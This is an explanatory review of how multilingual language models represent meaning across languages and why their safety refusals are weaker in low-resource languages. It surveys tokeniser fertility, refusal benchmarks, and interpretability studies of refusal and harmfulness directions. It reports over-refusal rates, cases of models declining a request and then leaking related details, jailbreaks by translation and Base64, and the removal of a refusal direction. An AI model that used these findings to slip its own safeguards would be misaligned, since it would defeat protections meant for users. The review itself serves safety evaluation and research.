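Some web pages, such as online dictionaries and theses with bilingual abstracts, put two languages side by side. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. Replacing the documents that mixed the two languages with single-language ones lowered a score for how well Chinese sentences matched their English translations inside the model from 0.66 to 0.43.

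Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a much smaller effect on sentences. They trained models on English plus French, German or Spanish, with and without the 2% of documents that contained both languages. Halfway through the layers, a sentence's state was closest to that of its translation in 93.7% of cases with the mixed documents and 92.5% without them. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. Translation quality on the standard BLEU scale dropped from 22.3 to 9.8 without the mixed documents. It recovered to 20.2 when they restored only the translated documents, but only to 12.4 when they restored only those that switch languages without translating.

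The two studies used different data, which could explain the gap. Shao and colleagues used equal amounts of text in languages that share an alphabet, so plenty of anchors remained. Wang and colleagues used a hundred times more English than Chinese, and the two scripts have little in common. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models on English, Dutch and Chinese, and also found that mixed-language text aligned translations most clearly when the scripts differed. The alignment persisted when training continued on single-language documents.

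In Doshi and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages, the amount of training text needed for alignment was inversely proportional to the share of mixed text, so a model with a tenth of the mixing needed ten times as much text. This puts a language with little text, few mixed documents and its own script at a disadvantage.

### Limited capacity

A model has a limited number of weights, so it may not have room for a separate version of every concept in every language. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) looked for signs of this in checkpoints of BLOOM-560M, copies of the model saved during training. For each of 200 concepts, the paper identified the 500 neurons (single units in the perceptrons) that best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept, separately in each language. The overlap between languages grew during training, until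 about a sixth of these neurons were the same for any two languages.

Riemenschneider and Frank then switched on neurons they had identified using Spanish sentences and let the model write freely. At 10,000 training steps, the model wrote mostly in Spanish. At 400,000 steps, the "earthquake" neurons led it to write about earthquakes in English. They conclude that the model first forms a separate concept for each language and later merges them.

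This fits the capacity explanation but doesn't show that capacity is the cause. If limited capacity were the main reason for sharing, larger models should share less, but Lindsey and colleagues found more overlap in the larger of two Claude models. Zhou's models each stored only one language and still arrived at similar arrangements. Limited capacity could still be one reason a model uses the same coordinates for several languages.

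### When the shared space appears

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, followed the shared space through 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, an open model trained mainly on European languages. At each checkpoint, they repeated Dumas and colleagues' patching experiment. For example, while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into Chinese, they replaced its state at the Estonian word with an average state for "mill" and checked whether it wrote the Chinese for "mill". Each average covered up to 42 language pairs, none of which included English or either language in the translation being tested.

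Dumas and colleagues had used simple words in their test. Körner and colleagues used 398 nouns, including abstract and rare ones, that human translators had translated into each language. They also checked the whole word instead of only its first token.

For most language pairs, from early in pretraining, patching produced the new word at least about as often as directly asking the model to translate it. States from an English copying task did not work much earlier in training than the multilingual averages. These results are evidence against a long stage of separate concepts for each language, and so conflict with Riemenschneider and Frank's account. Both sets of results could hold if different neurons write to the same direction in the residual stream, since one study compared neurons and the other used whole states. The two studies also used different models.

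Native speakers who checked the outputs found that some of the apparent gains from patching were changes of word sense. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model answered "avocado" when asked directly but "attorney" when the average was patched in, probably because the other languages shared only that sense. Many wrong answers were related to the right one, such as "arrow" for "archer". A state can therefore carry a rough meaning before a precise one, which could matter for requests whose harm depends on a detail.

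Patching helped most when the output was English, less for Chinese and least for Russian. English made up half of the text in the main phase of training, Chinese 3–4% and Russian 2–3%. The model mostly failed to translate Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its training data. Cantonese was also missing, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it is close to Mandarin.

Direct translation improved in the last tenth of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suggest this happened because the developers had switched from translations paired mainly with English to texts aligned across several languages. But the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34% at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

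### Little data and distant languages

Low-resource languages are often distant from English, so it is hard to tell whether scarce data or linguistic distance causes the poor mapping. Zhou and colleagues could partly separate the two because their models were all trained on similar amounts of text. Related languages had more similar representations, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Grammatical distance was the best single predictor of similarity.

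They also compared English with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic. The gap between matched and shuffled sentences was roughly 0.4 to 0.6, lowest for Amharic, compared with 0.59 for Chinese and 0.62 for French. Swahili therefore comes almost as close to English as French does when both have the same amount of training text. Its difficulties in ordinary multilingual models probably come more from the small amount of Swahili in their training text than from the language itself. Doshi and colleagues found the same effect in their artificial languages, where reducing one language's share of the training text weakened its similarity to the other.

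Scarce data also seems to make states within a language harder to tell apart. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) compared 30 languages in nine models and found that states in low-resource languages were closer together. If a harmful request and a harmless one have nearly the same state, later layers have less to distinguish them by. Amharic did not fit the pattern for its amount of data. It shared no tokens with the other languages in the study, so it also lacked anchors.

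### Tokenisers that split words into many pieces

A tokeniser builds its vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that are frequent in its own training text. Rare words remain in pieces, and rare characters can even remain as separate bytes. Tokeniser fertility measures this:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words.

The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* uses the sentence "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." It has 11 words. If each word is one token, and the comma and full stop are one each, that makes 13 tokens and a fertility of 13/11, or about 1.2. In Swahili, the sentence is "Ningependa kununua tiketi ya treni kwenda Tokyo, tafadhali", which has eight words. Suppose a tokeniser splits these words into 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 4 pieces. With the punctuation this makes 21 tokens, so the fertility is 21/8, or about 2.6. (These splits are made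 up for illustration.)

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is 2.2 times as high as in English, but the Swahili sentence has only 1.6 times as many tokens because it uses fewer words. "Ningependa", for example, means "I would like". Comparing fertility can therefore overstate how many extra tokens are needed in languages that express more in each word.

*The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) measured fertility on translations of the same text and found about 1.2 for English and about 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found larger differences with GPT-5's tokeniser. The median African language had 1.88 times the fertility of English, Amharic 7.4 times, and Bambara in the N'Ko script 8.9 times. Gemma 4's tokeniser was the best of the 11 Somide compared, but its average fertility was still 2.38 times that of English.

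High fertility could weaken the mapping because the early layers have to assemble each word from fragments that mean little on their own. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy on exam questions fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects, although only 12 of these results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Higher fertility also correlates with weaker detection of harmful requests, which a later section examines. But languages with little training text tend to have high fertility, so we can't tell from these correlations which of the two is responsible.

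*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared Bashkir with Turkish, which also builds long words from many parts but has more text available. Across all six models, fertility ranged from 3.0 to 3.75 in Turkish and from 2.9 to 7.8 in Bashkir. This suggests that scarce data is more to blame than word structure. However, adding data does not always lower fertility. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports that raising Nepali's share of the tokeniser's training text did not help, because an earlier step that splits text into word-like chunks did not treat Nepali vowel signs as letters.

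*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate the effects of data and fertility statistically. The study computed a direction for the model's assistant persona in each of 30 languages. A language's share of web text predicted how close its direction was to the English one, even after controlling for fertility. Fertility also had a smaller, separate association with closeness.

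## How much less often do current models refuse outside English, and how is that measured?

Researchers first noticed that models refuse less often outside English by translating harmful requests and counting how many the model answered. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) summarizes two of these studies. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that translating requests into low-resource languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and in 2024, Deng and colleagues found that harmful replies were more likely in such languages. Developers have since replaced those models.

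As of 2026, the best-documented recent models refuse almost as often in other widely spoken languages as they do in English. Several tests have found much lower refusal rates in low-resource languages, but mostly in smaller or older models, and the tests' methods can exaggerate or hide the difference.

### What developers report

Anthropic published two rates for seven languages in its February 2026 system card (the report released with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. The first is the share of replies to harmful prompts that were harmless. The second is the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts on sensitive topics that the model refused. Anthropic does not name the grader alongside these results.

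| Language | Opus 4.6: harmless replies to harmful prompts | Opus 4.6: over-refusal | Sonnet 4.5: harmless replies to harmful prompts | Sonnet 4.5: over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% | 98.60% | 0.04% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% | 98.19% | 0.07% |
| Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% | 97.34% | 0.14% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% | 98.46% | 0.09% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% | 97.92% | 0.13% |
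| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% | 97.09% | 0.08% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% | 98.04% | 0.06% |

Opus 4.6 handled harmful prompts worst in English. In Arabic it gave fewer harmful replies, but it also refused about three times as many harmless prompts, so it may be more cautious in Arabic without being any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Caution can't fully explain the English result, though, because in Russian the model did at least as well as in English on both measures. The older Sonnet 4.5 followed the more familiar pattern, doing best in English and worst in Korean, where it scored 1.5 points lower. Anthropic describes these tests as nearly saturated, so they can't show much of a gap between languages.

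Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers the same seven languages but pools their results. The model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful prompts without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and to 99.53% with the one it has on claude.ai. Over-refusal was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. The effect of the system prompt is larger than any difference between languages in the February table, so a refusal rate means little unless the reader knows whether the model was tested with its system prompt.

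The same problem makes a gap harder to explain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, points out that weaker safety outside English could come from the model or from the separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. It recommends testing each on its own.

Other developers' documents give less detail. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety as a single change from the previous model, pooled across languages. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers two content-classification models, reports results in 14 languages, but on exam questions that measure knowledge, not refusal.

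### Tests in low-resource languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests with human graders, run by government institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. The institutes tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. A language model graded the replies, but human annotators decided the final grades. In every language, the share of acceptable replies was within about 10–15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese also scored below English, so the gap was not limited to low-resource languages. The results come from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators.

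*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports a much larger gap in four West African languages. Faruna ran the LSR set, which has 14 harmful prompts per language, on Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of the prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

Three features of the test make these figures hard to interpret:

- **The prompts differ in more than language.** The English ones are blunt. Those in the other languages carry the same intent in a culturally familiar frame, such as a historical drama. Faruna wrote them this way to match how native speakers might phrase a request, but the test can't separate the effect of the language from that of the frame.
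- **The detector looks for English phrases.** It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I can't" or has fewer than 20 words. A longer refusal written entirely in Yoruba would count as compliance.
- **The sample is small.** One prompt changes a rate by seven points, so the order of the four languages could easily be chance.

Faruna also documents one harmful answer in each language, so at least some of the gap is real. The paper summarises the gap with a score for the share of English refusals that disappear:

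score = 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English).

For Igala, this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is 0.90 − 0.35. The scores for the other three languages are also simple differences, so all four understate the loss as the paper defines it.

*AfriGuard* (October 2026) compared how often models refused unsafe prompts in ten African languages and in English translation. Models refused the English versions more often. Refusal rates were low in most of the African languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the exceptions. These rates came from an existing evaluator. The researchers' own refusal detector found more refusals in the African languages, possibly because it could read longer replies without cutting them off.

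### How translation and grading change the result

Most tests translate English prompts, often by machine. If a translation weakens the harmful part of a request, the model may be right to answer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check their machine translations of 296 harmful requests. It rated 97% of the Haitian Creole translations as fully preserving both the meaning and the harmful intent, but only 74% of the Igbo ones. A good translation can still sound foreign. For example, Vij and colleagues mention translated prompts that keep English names, which makes them mixed-language text.

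Grading the replies is also hard. One approach is to translate them into English, where the grader is usually most reliable. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same 163 replies to Igbo requests both in Igbo and in English translation. It rated 46.6% of them harmful in Igbo and 57.1% harmful in translation. That ten-point difference comes entirely from the grading, and it is as large as some of the gaps such tests are meant to measure.

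The results also depend on the grader. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o gave the same score as a native speaker for 85% of English replies, 81% of Chinese ones and 78% of Hindi ones. Nawal and colleagues had no native speakers to check Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, so they compared GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated fewer replies harmful in all four languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that in the government institutes' test, the automated grader differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu.

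Raw agreement can also make a grader look more reliable than it is. If two graders each label 90% of replies as refusals at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. *SomaliBench Eval* reports both raw agreement and kappa for its own grader, based on a native speaker's check of a sample.

Refusals also take different forms across languages. Vij and colleagues found that models avoided blunt rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which the annotators linked to politeness. A detector built around English refusals could miss these gentler refusals. It could also mistake a harmful reply for a refusal, since in languages including Malay and Swahili the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful answer. Similarly, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit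 request and then gave related practical details. Anthropic's graders counted many such replies as harmful, but a test that checked only for refusal phrases would have counted them as safe.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts, so tests also need harmless ones. Small models can refuse many harmless prompts outside English. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, Mistral-7B v0.2 refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused roughly 22–33% in most languages, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest.

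Refusal rates are much lower for stronger models on ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages, with 400 replies per language from each model, and counted only explicit refusals that gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused 16 times, 14 of them in Zulu (2.0% of questions) or Swahili (1.5%). The newer GPT-5.4 refused two of 3,600 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

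A model with a high refusal rate on harmless prompts may be too cautious, or it may not understand the prompts. For example, a model that can barely read Punjabi may decline because it doesn't know what the user wants. It may refuse harmful prompts for the same reason, which can make it look safer than it is.

### When a harmless reply is not a refusal

A reply to a harmful request can be harmless because the model refused, misunderstood the request, or couldn't write anything usable in the language. In a made-up example, a small model understands every English request and refuses 70% of them, so it gives harmful answers to 30%. In Swahili it understands only 30% of requests and refuses 40% of those. It gives harmful answers to 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of the Swahili requests, so it looks safer in Swahili even though it refuses a smaller share of the requests it understands.

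Now suppose a larger model has the same refusal rates but understands 90% of the Swahili requests. It gives harmful answers to 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% of all Swahili requests. Both models refuse too few of the Swahili requests they understand, but only the larger model's harm rate is high enough to show it.

Nawal and colleagues looked for this effect in ten models that could fetch web pages. Each harmful request came with the address of a page that directly supported it. The model decided whether to fetch the page and, if it did, used the contents to write a reply. In the main experiment, the researchers translated the request into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole but kept the page and the instructions in English.

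The decision to fetch is useful evidence because it needs no grader, since the model either calls the tool or doesn't. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages, and every model's average was higher outside English. When a model didn't fetch the page, its reply was harmful only 2.0% of the time, although this rose to 24.5% for Gemma 4 31B in Igbo.

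The table compares English with the average for the four low-resource languages. The last three columns show shares of the replies that models wrote after fetching the page. They don't add up to 100% because a few replies were borderline. GPT-4o classified replies as harmful or not, and GPT-5.4 mini classified a sample of those that weren't, so the refused and unusable shares are estimates.

| Models | Request language | Page fetched | Harmful reply | Refused | Unusable reply |
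| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four open models, 3–14 billion weights | English | 61.7% | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| | Low-resource | 92.1% | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| Two open models, 27–31 billion weights | English | 33.1% | 56.0% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| | Low-resource | 39.9% | 62.8% | 24.6% | 9.5% |
| Four commercial models | English | 39.1% | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% |
| | Low-resource | 70.9% | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% |

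In low-resource languages, the smallest models gave fewer harmful replies but didn't refuse more often. More of their replies were generic, garbled or about something else, which makes the models look safer if only harmful replies are counted. Among the replies that GPT-4o rated harmless, real refusals made up 70.1% in English, compared with 27.3% in Igbo and 23.3% in Lao.

To measure understanding directly, the researchers removed the tool and asked each model to summarise the request in English. The smallest models identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 48.4% in Haitian Creole, 44.0% in Swahili, 27.1% in Lao and 10.0% in Igbo. They then compared harm rates for the same requests across languages, excluding requests for copyrighted text. When the small models had understood the translated request, the harm rate was 71.0% in the low-resource language, compared with 67.9%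 in English. When they had not understood it, the rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English. More than half of the replies to requests they had not understood were still harmful, probably because the English page supplied the content.

The commercial models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which now have successors. They recovered between 73.5% and 94.7% of the goals in the four languages. They refused less often than in English and, because they still understood most of the requests, gave more harmful replies. The two mid-sized open models recovered 60.1–92.9% of the goals, and their harm rate also rose, mainly because of Qwen3.5.

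This comparison doesn't prove that comprehension causes the difference, because the groups also differ in training and safeguards. Among the open models, better comprehension of a language went with more harmful replies (a correlation of 0.42). Among the commercial models, the correlation was −0.39, though this could be due to chance. Better comprehension may help a weak model answer a harmful request, but help a strong model recognize the request as harmful and refuse.

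### Is the language itself the cause?

Nawal and colleagues tested whether the extra fetching occurs simply because models call tools more readily when a request is not in English. They asked for harmless summaries of the same pages, and the commercial models fetched the page about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the models were worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

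The effect also appeared when the request contained no web address and the model had to choose a page itself. In these cases, the commercial models tried to fetch a page for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and for 23.9–57.9% in the other languages.

Poor translation explains some of the increase. When the researchers kept only the 202 Igbo requests that all three automated checkers had accepted, the average increase over English for the ten models shrank from 27.5 points to 23.3. They also translated requests back into English before showing them to the commercial models:

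| Original translation | Fetched in that language | Fetched after translation back into English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Hindi | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | 42.7% |
| Igbo | 73.3% | 50.0% |

The rate for the original English requests was 39.1%. For Swahili and Igbo, most of the increase disappeared when the requests were translated back into English, which suggests that the language was mainly responsible. For Chinese and Hindi, the small increase hardly changed. Translation had probably made those requests look less harmful, and the models may refuse about as well in Chinese and Hindi as in English at this stage. The second translation could have softened the requests further, so the test can't show exactly how much of the increase came from the language and how much from translation.

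In another experiment, commercial models gave harmful replies more often when they had to answer in a language other than English. The request stayed in English, the page was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, and the researchers told the model to answer either in English or in the page's language. Among requests for which the models fetched the page both times, the share of harmful replies was 50.3% in English and 57.4% in the page's language. With GPT-5.5 as a second grader, the share rose from 48.7% to 54.1%. Translating the page without changing the language of the reply produced no consistent increase.

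Most of the rise in harmful replies came from answers in Chinese and Hindi, where it averaged 12.3 points. Of the replies that became harmful, 52% had been refusals when the model had to answer in English. The models read the same English request both times, so misunderstanding it can't explain the change. In the Othello experiments, too, what the models newly learned in one language carried over to others only when they always answered in the same language.

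## What inside a model produces a refusal, and why might it reach less far than understanding?

A chat model usually begins a refusal with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that". The first word depends on the model's internal state at the last token before the reply, so this state has to differ between requests the model will refuse and those it will answer. Researchers have mostly looked for this difference using English prompts. The difference could also appear when the request is in French if it comes from what the request means, but there is less reason to expect this if it comes from English wording.

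### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They gave each model harmful and harmless prompts, saved its internal states at a position after the user's text, and computed a difference of means:

r = (average state for harmful prompts) − (average state for harmless prompts).

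The projection of a new state h onto this direction is h · r̂, where r̂ is r divided by its own length.

In the toy model, the first two coordinates still stand for language and topic, but the third now stands for harm. Two harmful English prompts have states (5, 2, 3) and (5, −2, 5), and two harmless ones have states (5, 2, −1) and (5, −2, 1). The averages are (5, 0, 4) and (5, 0, 0), so r = (0, 0, 4) and r̂ = (0, 0, 1). Language and topic cancel out because both groups have the same mix of them. The projection of the first harmful prompt onto r̂ is 3.

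To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, Arditi and colleagues changed it in two ways:

- **Removal** replaces h with h − (h · r̂) r̂. The first harmful prompt goes from (5, 2, 3) to (5, 2, 0). If the model needs this part of the state in order to refuse, it should now refuse less.
- **Addition** replaces h with h + αr, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the harmless prompt at (5, 2, −1) moves to (5, 2, 3), which is the state of the harmful prompt on the same topic. If this part of the state is enough to cause a refusal, the model should now refuse a harmless request.

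Both predictions held in all 13 models.

The experiment does not establish what the direction represents. A well-trained model refuses ordinary harmful prompts and answers ordinary harmless ones, so the two groups differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model is about to refuse. The direction also contains something other than refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8.

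### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. Chat software adds fixed markers after each user message to show where the message ends and the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that refusal depended heavily on these markers, although the markers are the same for every request. They therefore compared the model's internal state at the last token of the request with its state at the last marker. Both positions can draw on the whole request.

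The most informative prompts were harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that they refused. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the request, the models' internal states for the answered harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, and the states for the refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the last marker, the states were instead closer to those for requests that the model had treated the same way. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

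Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two directions by refusal rates alone. They therefore asked the model about a request instead of having it carry the request out. For example, they told it that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". It still did with the refusal direction added, but adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly".

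The second of these results is weaker evidence than the first, because "No" is itself a refusal-like word. When the request really was harmful and the correct answer was "Certainly", adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The direction may therefore favour negative words whatever the question, in which case the unchanged answer about the cake is little evidence of how the model assessed the request. The switch to "Certainly" is more convincing, since a direction that only promoted refusal words would not produce it. A reader of the researchers' post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised a similar objection, that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The reply was that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for a direction that makes the model produce refusal words.

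Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked the separation in 15 models, using prompts that some models refused and others answered. For each pair of models, A and B, they took the prompts on which the two disagreed. They then measured how well a score read from A's states predicted A's refusals, how well the same kind of score from B's states predicted B's, and combined the results:

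Π = (AUROC for A) + (AUROC for B) − 1.

On these prompts, A refuses exactly when B answers. If the score measured only a property of the prompt and was the same in both models, an AUROC of 0.70 for A would mean 0.30 for B, and Π would be 0. A positive Π means that each model's score follows its own decisions. For Zhao's measure, the median Π was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last marker. The model's probability of opening with a refusal word gave 0.45. This supports the separation, although Π would not detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

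Mishra and colleagues found weaker evidence that the first position captures harm. They tested it on requests reworded so that harmful ones sounded more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, Zhao's measure had a median AUROC of 0.65, while a simple classifier using only the words and word pairs in the prompt reached 0.75. A trained probe on the same internal states did better, at 0.81, but so did a classifier using a general-purpose numerical summary of the text. What looks like recognition of harm may therefore be at least partly sensitivity to wording, nearly all of which changes in translation.

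The two directions are also more separate in some layers than in others. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed both from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most alike in the middle layers and moved apart in the late ones. Mishra and colleagues found that readings at the last marker began to follow the model's own decision about 40–50% of the way through the layers. Both results fit the idea that the model first registers something about the request and later turns it into a decision, but neither shows the steps in between.

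### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can control refusal, which doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for more by optimisation. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped refusals of harmful ones while changing answers to harmless ones as little as possible.

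They then looked for whole regions of such directions. In a cone with basis directions b₁ to b_N, every direction has the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Every direction in such a cone has to control refusal. In a toy model, a two-dimensional cone built from (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would also contain mixtures such as (0, 0.6, 0.8), and these would have to control refusal too. The effect on refusal weakened as the researchers added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

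The basis directions are perpendicular, but this doesn't make them separate mechanisms. Although removing one coordinate leaves the others unchanged at that layer, later layers may normally use that coordinate to compute the others. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions where removing one did not change how strongly the other was present at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they are not all versions of the same mechanism.

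The search is biased towards directions that affect refusal when researchers intervene, and the model may not use all of them when it refuses on its own. But Wollschläger and colleagues found that changes to a prompt's text could weaken one of their independent directions, so at least that one responds to the input. They also optimised every direction towards the same example replies, which may have hidden other mechanisms.

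Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared different reasons for not doing what the user asks. Their 11 sets of prompts included dangerous requests, requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. For each set, they computed a direction in the model's activations that separates those prompts from harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

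Even so, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the directions differed mainly in the form of refusal they produced. Some made the model cite a policy, while others made it ask for more context or deflect. The effects differed more when directions were removed. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined about 30–50% of the prompts in the sets unrelated to safety.

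Geometry offers one way to reconcile these results. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 0). If movement along (1, 0) triggers refusal, a strong enough push along either of the first two will make the model refuse, and the rest of the push can affect the wording. Consistent with this, when Joad and colleagues broke the states down into smaller components, they found that many kinds of refusal shared a core of components and each kind also had some of its own.

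Harmfulness seems to be at least as varied as refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post about an open model, reports that different kinds of harm share a structured region but not a single direction. A translated request could therefore keep some of the components that lead to a refusal and lose others, and a projection onto one average direction might not show the loss.

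### What the names mean

Papers on this subject use the same names for different calculations and different names for the same one:

| Source | What the researchers subtract | Where they measure | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arditi and colleagues | Harmless prompts from harmful ones | After the request | Refusal direction |
| Wollschläger and colleagues, describing earlier work | Harmless prompts from harmful ones | Any chosen position | Both "refusal" and "harmfulness" direction |
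| Zhao and colleagues | Harmless prompts from harmful ones | Last token of the request | Harmfulness direction |
| Mishra and colleagues, one of several versions | Harmful prompts the model answered from harmful prompts it refused | Last token of the request or last marker | Refusal direction |
| Chua and colleagues, for replies | Harmful replies from refusals | First tokens of the reply | Refusal direction at the response |

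Perhaps the most direct way to isolate refusal is to subtract a model's activations on prompts it answers from its activations on prompts it refuses. In multilingual work, the difference can reflect language instead of refusal, for example if the model refuses mostly English prompts and answers mostly Swahili ones. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts avoids this as long as both groups contain the same mix of languages.

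From here on, "harmfulness direction" means a direction found by the harmful-minus-harmless calculation, wherever the researchers measured it, and "refusal direction" means one that affects the model's behaviour. The same direction can have both names, as the one that Arditi and colleagues found does.

### Why refusal might not keep up with understanding

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on any particular direction. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities in areas where it has never seen a refusal. In what the paper calls mismatched generalisation, the model can follow instructions in a new kind of input, but its safety training doesn't extend to that input. Apertus, for example, had far fewer languages in its post-training data than in pretraining.

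"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" uses Base64 as its main example of refusal reaching less far than understanding. It argues that large models learn the encoding from pretraining data, while safety data is unlikely to contain requests in such an unnatural form. In one Base64 test, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of 32 harmful prompts, compared with 3% when the prompts were in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% in the same test, but 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't follow the encoding.

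Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem and could make it worse, since each new ability adds inputs that safety training has to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", or safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

These models are now old, and the low rates of harmful answers that developers report for recent ones show that training can narrow such gaps. The explanation also rested on indirect evidence, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the safety data for GPT-4 or Claude and had to infer what it lacked from how the models behaved. They also described a second cause of failure, a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse, and we can't tell from a single failure which cause was at work.

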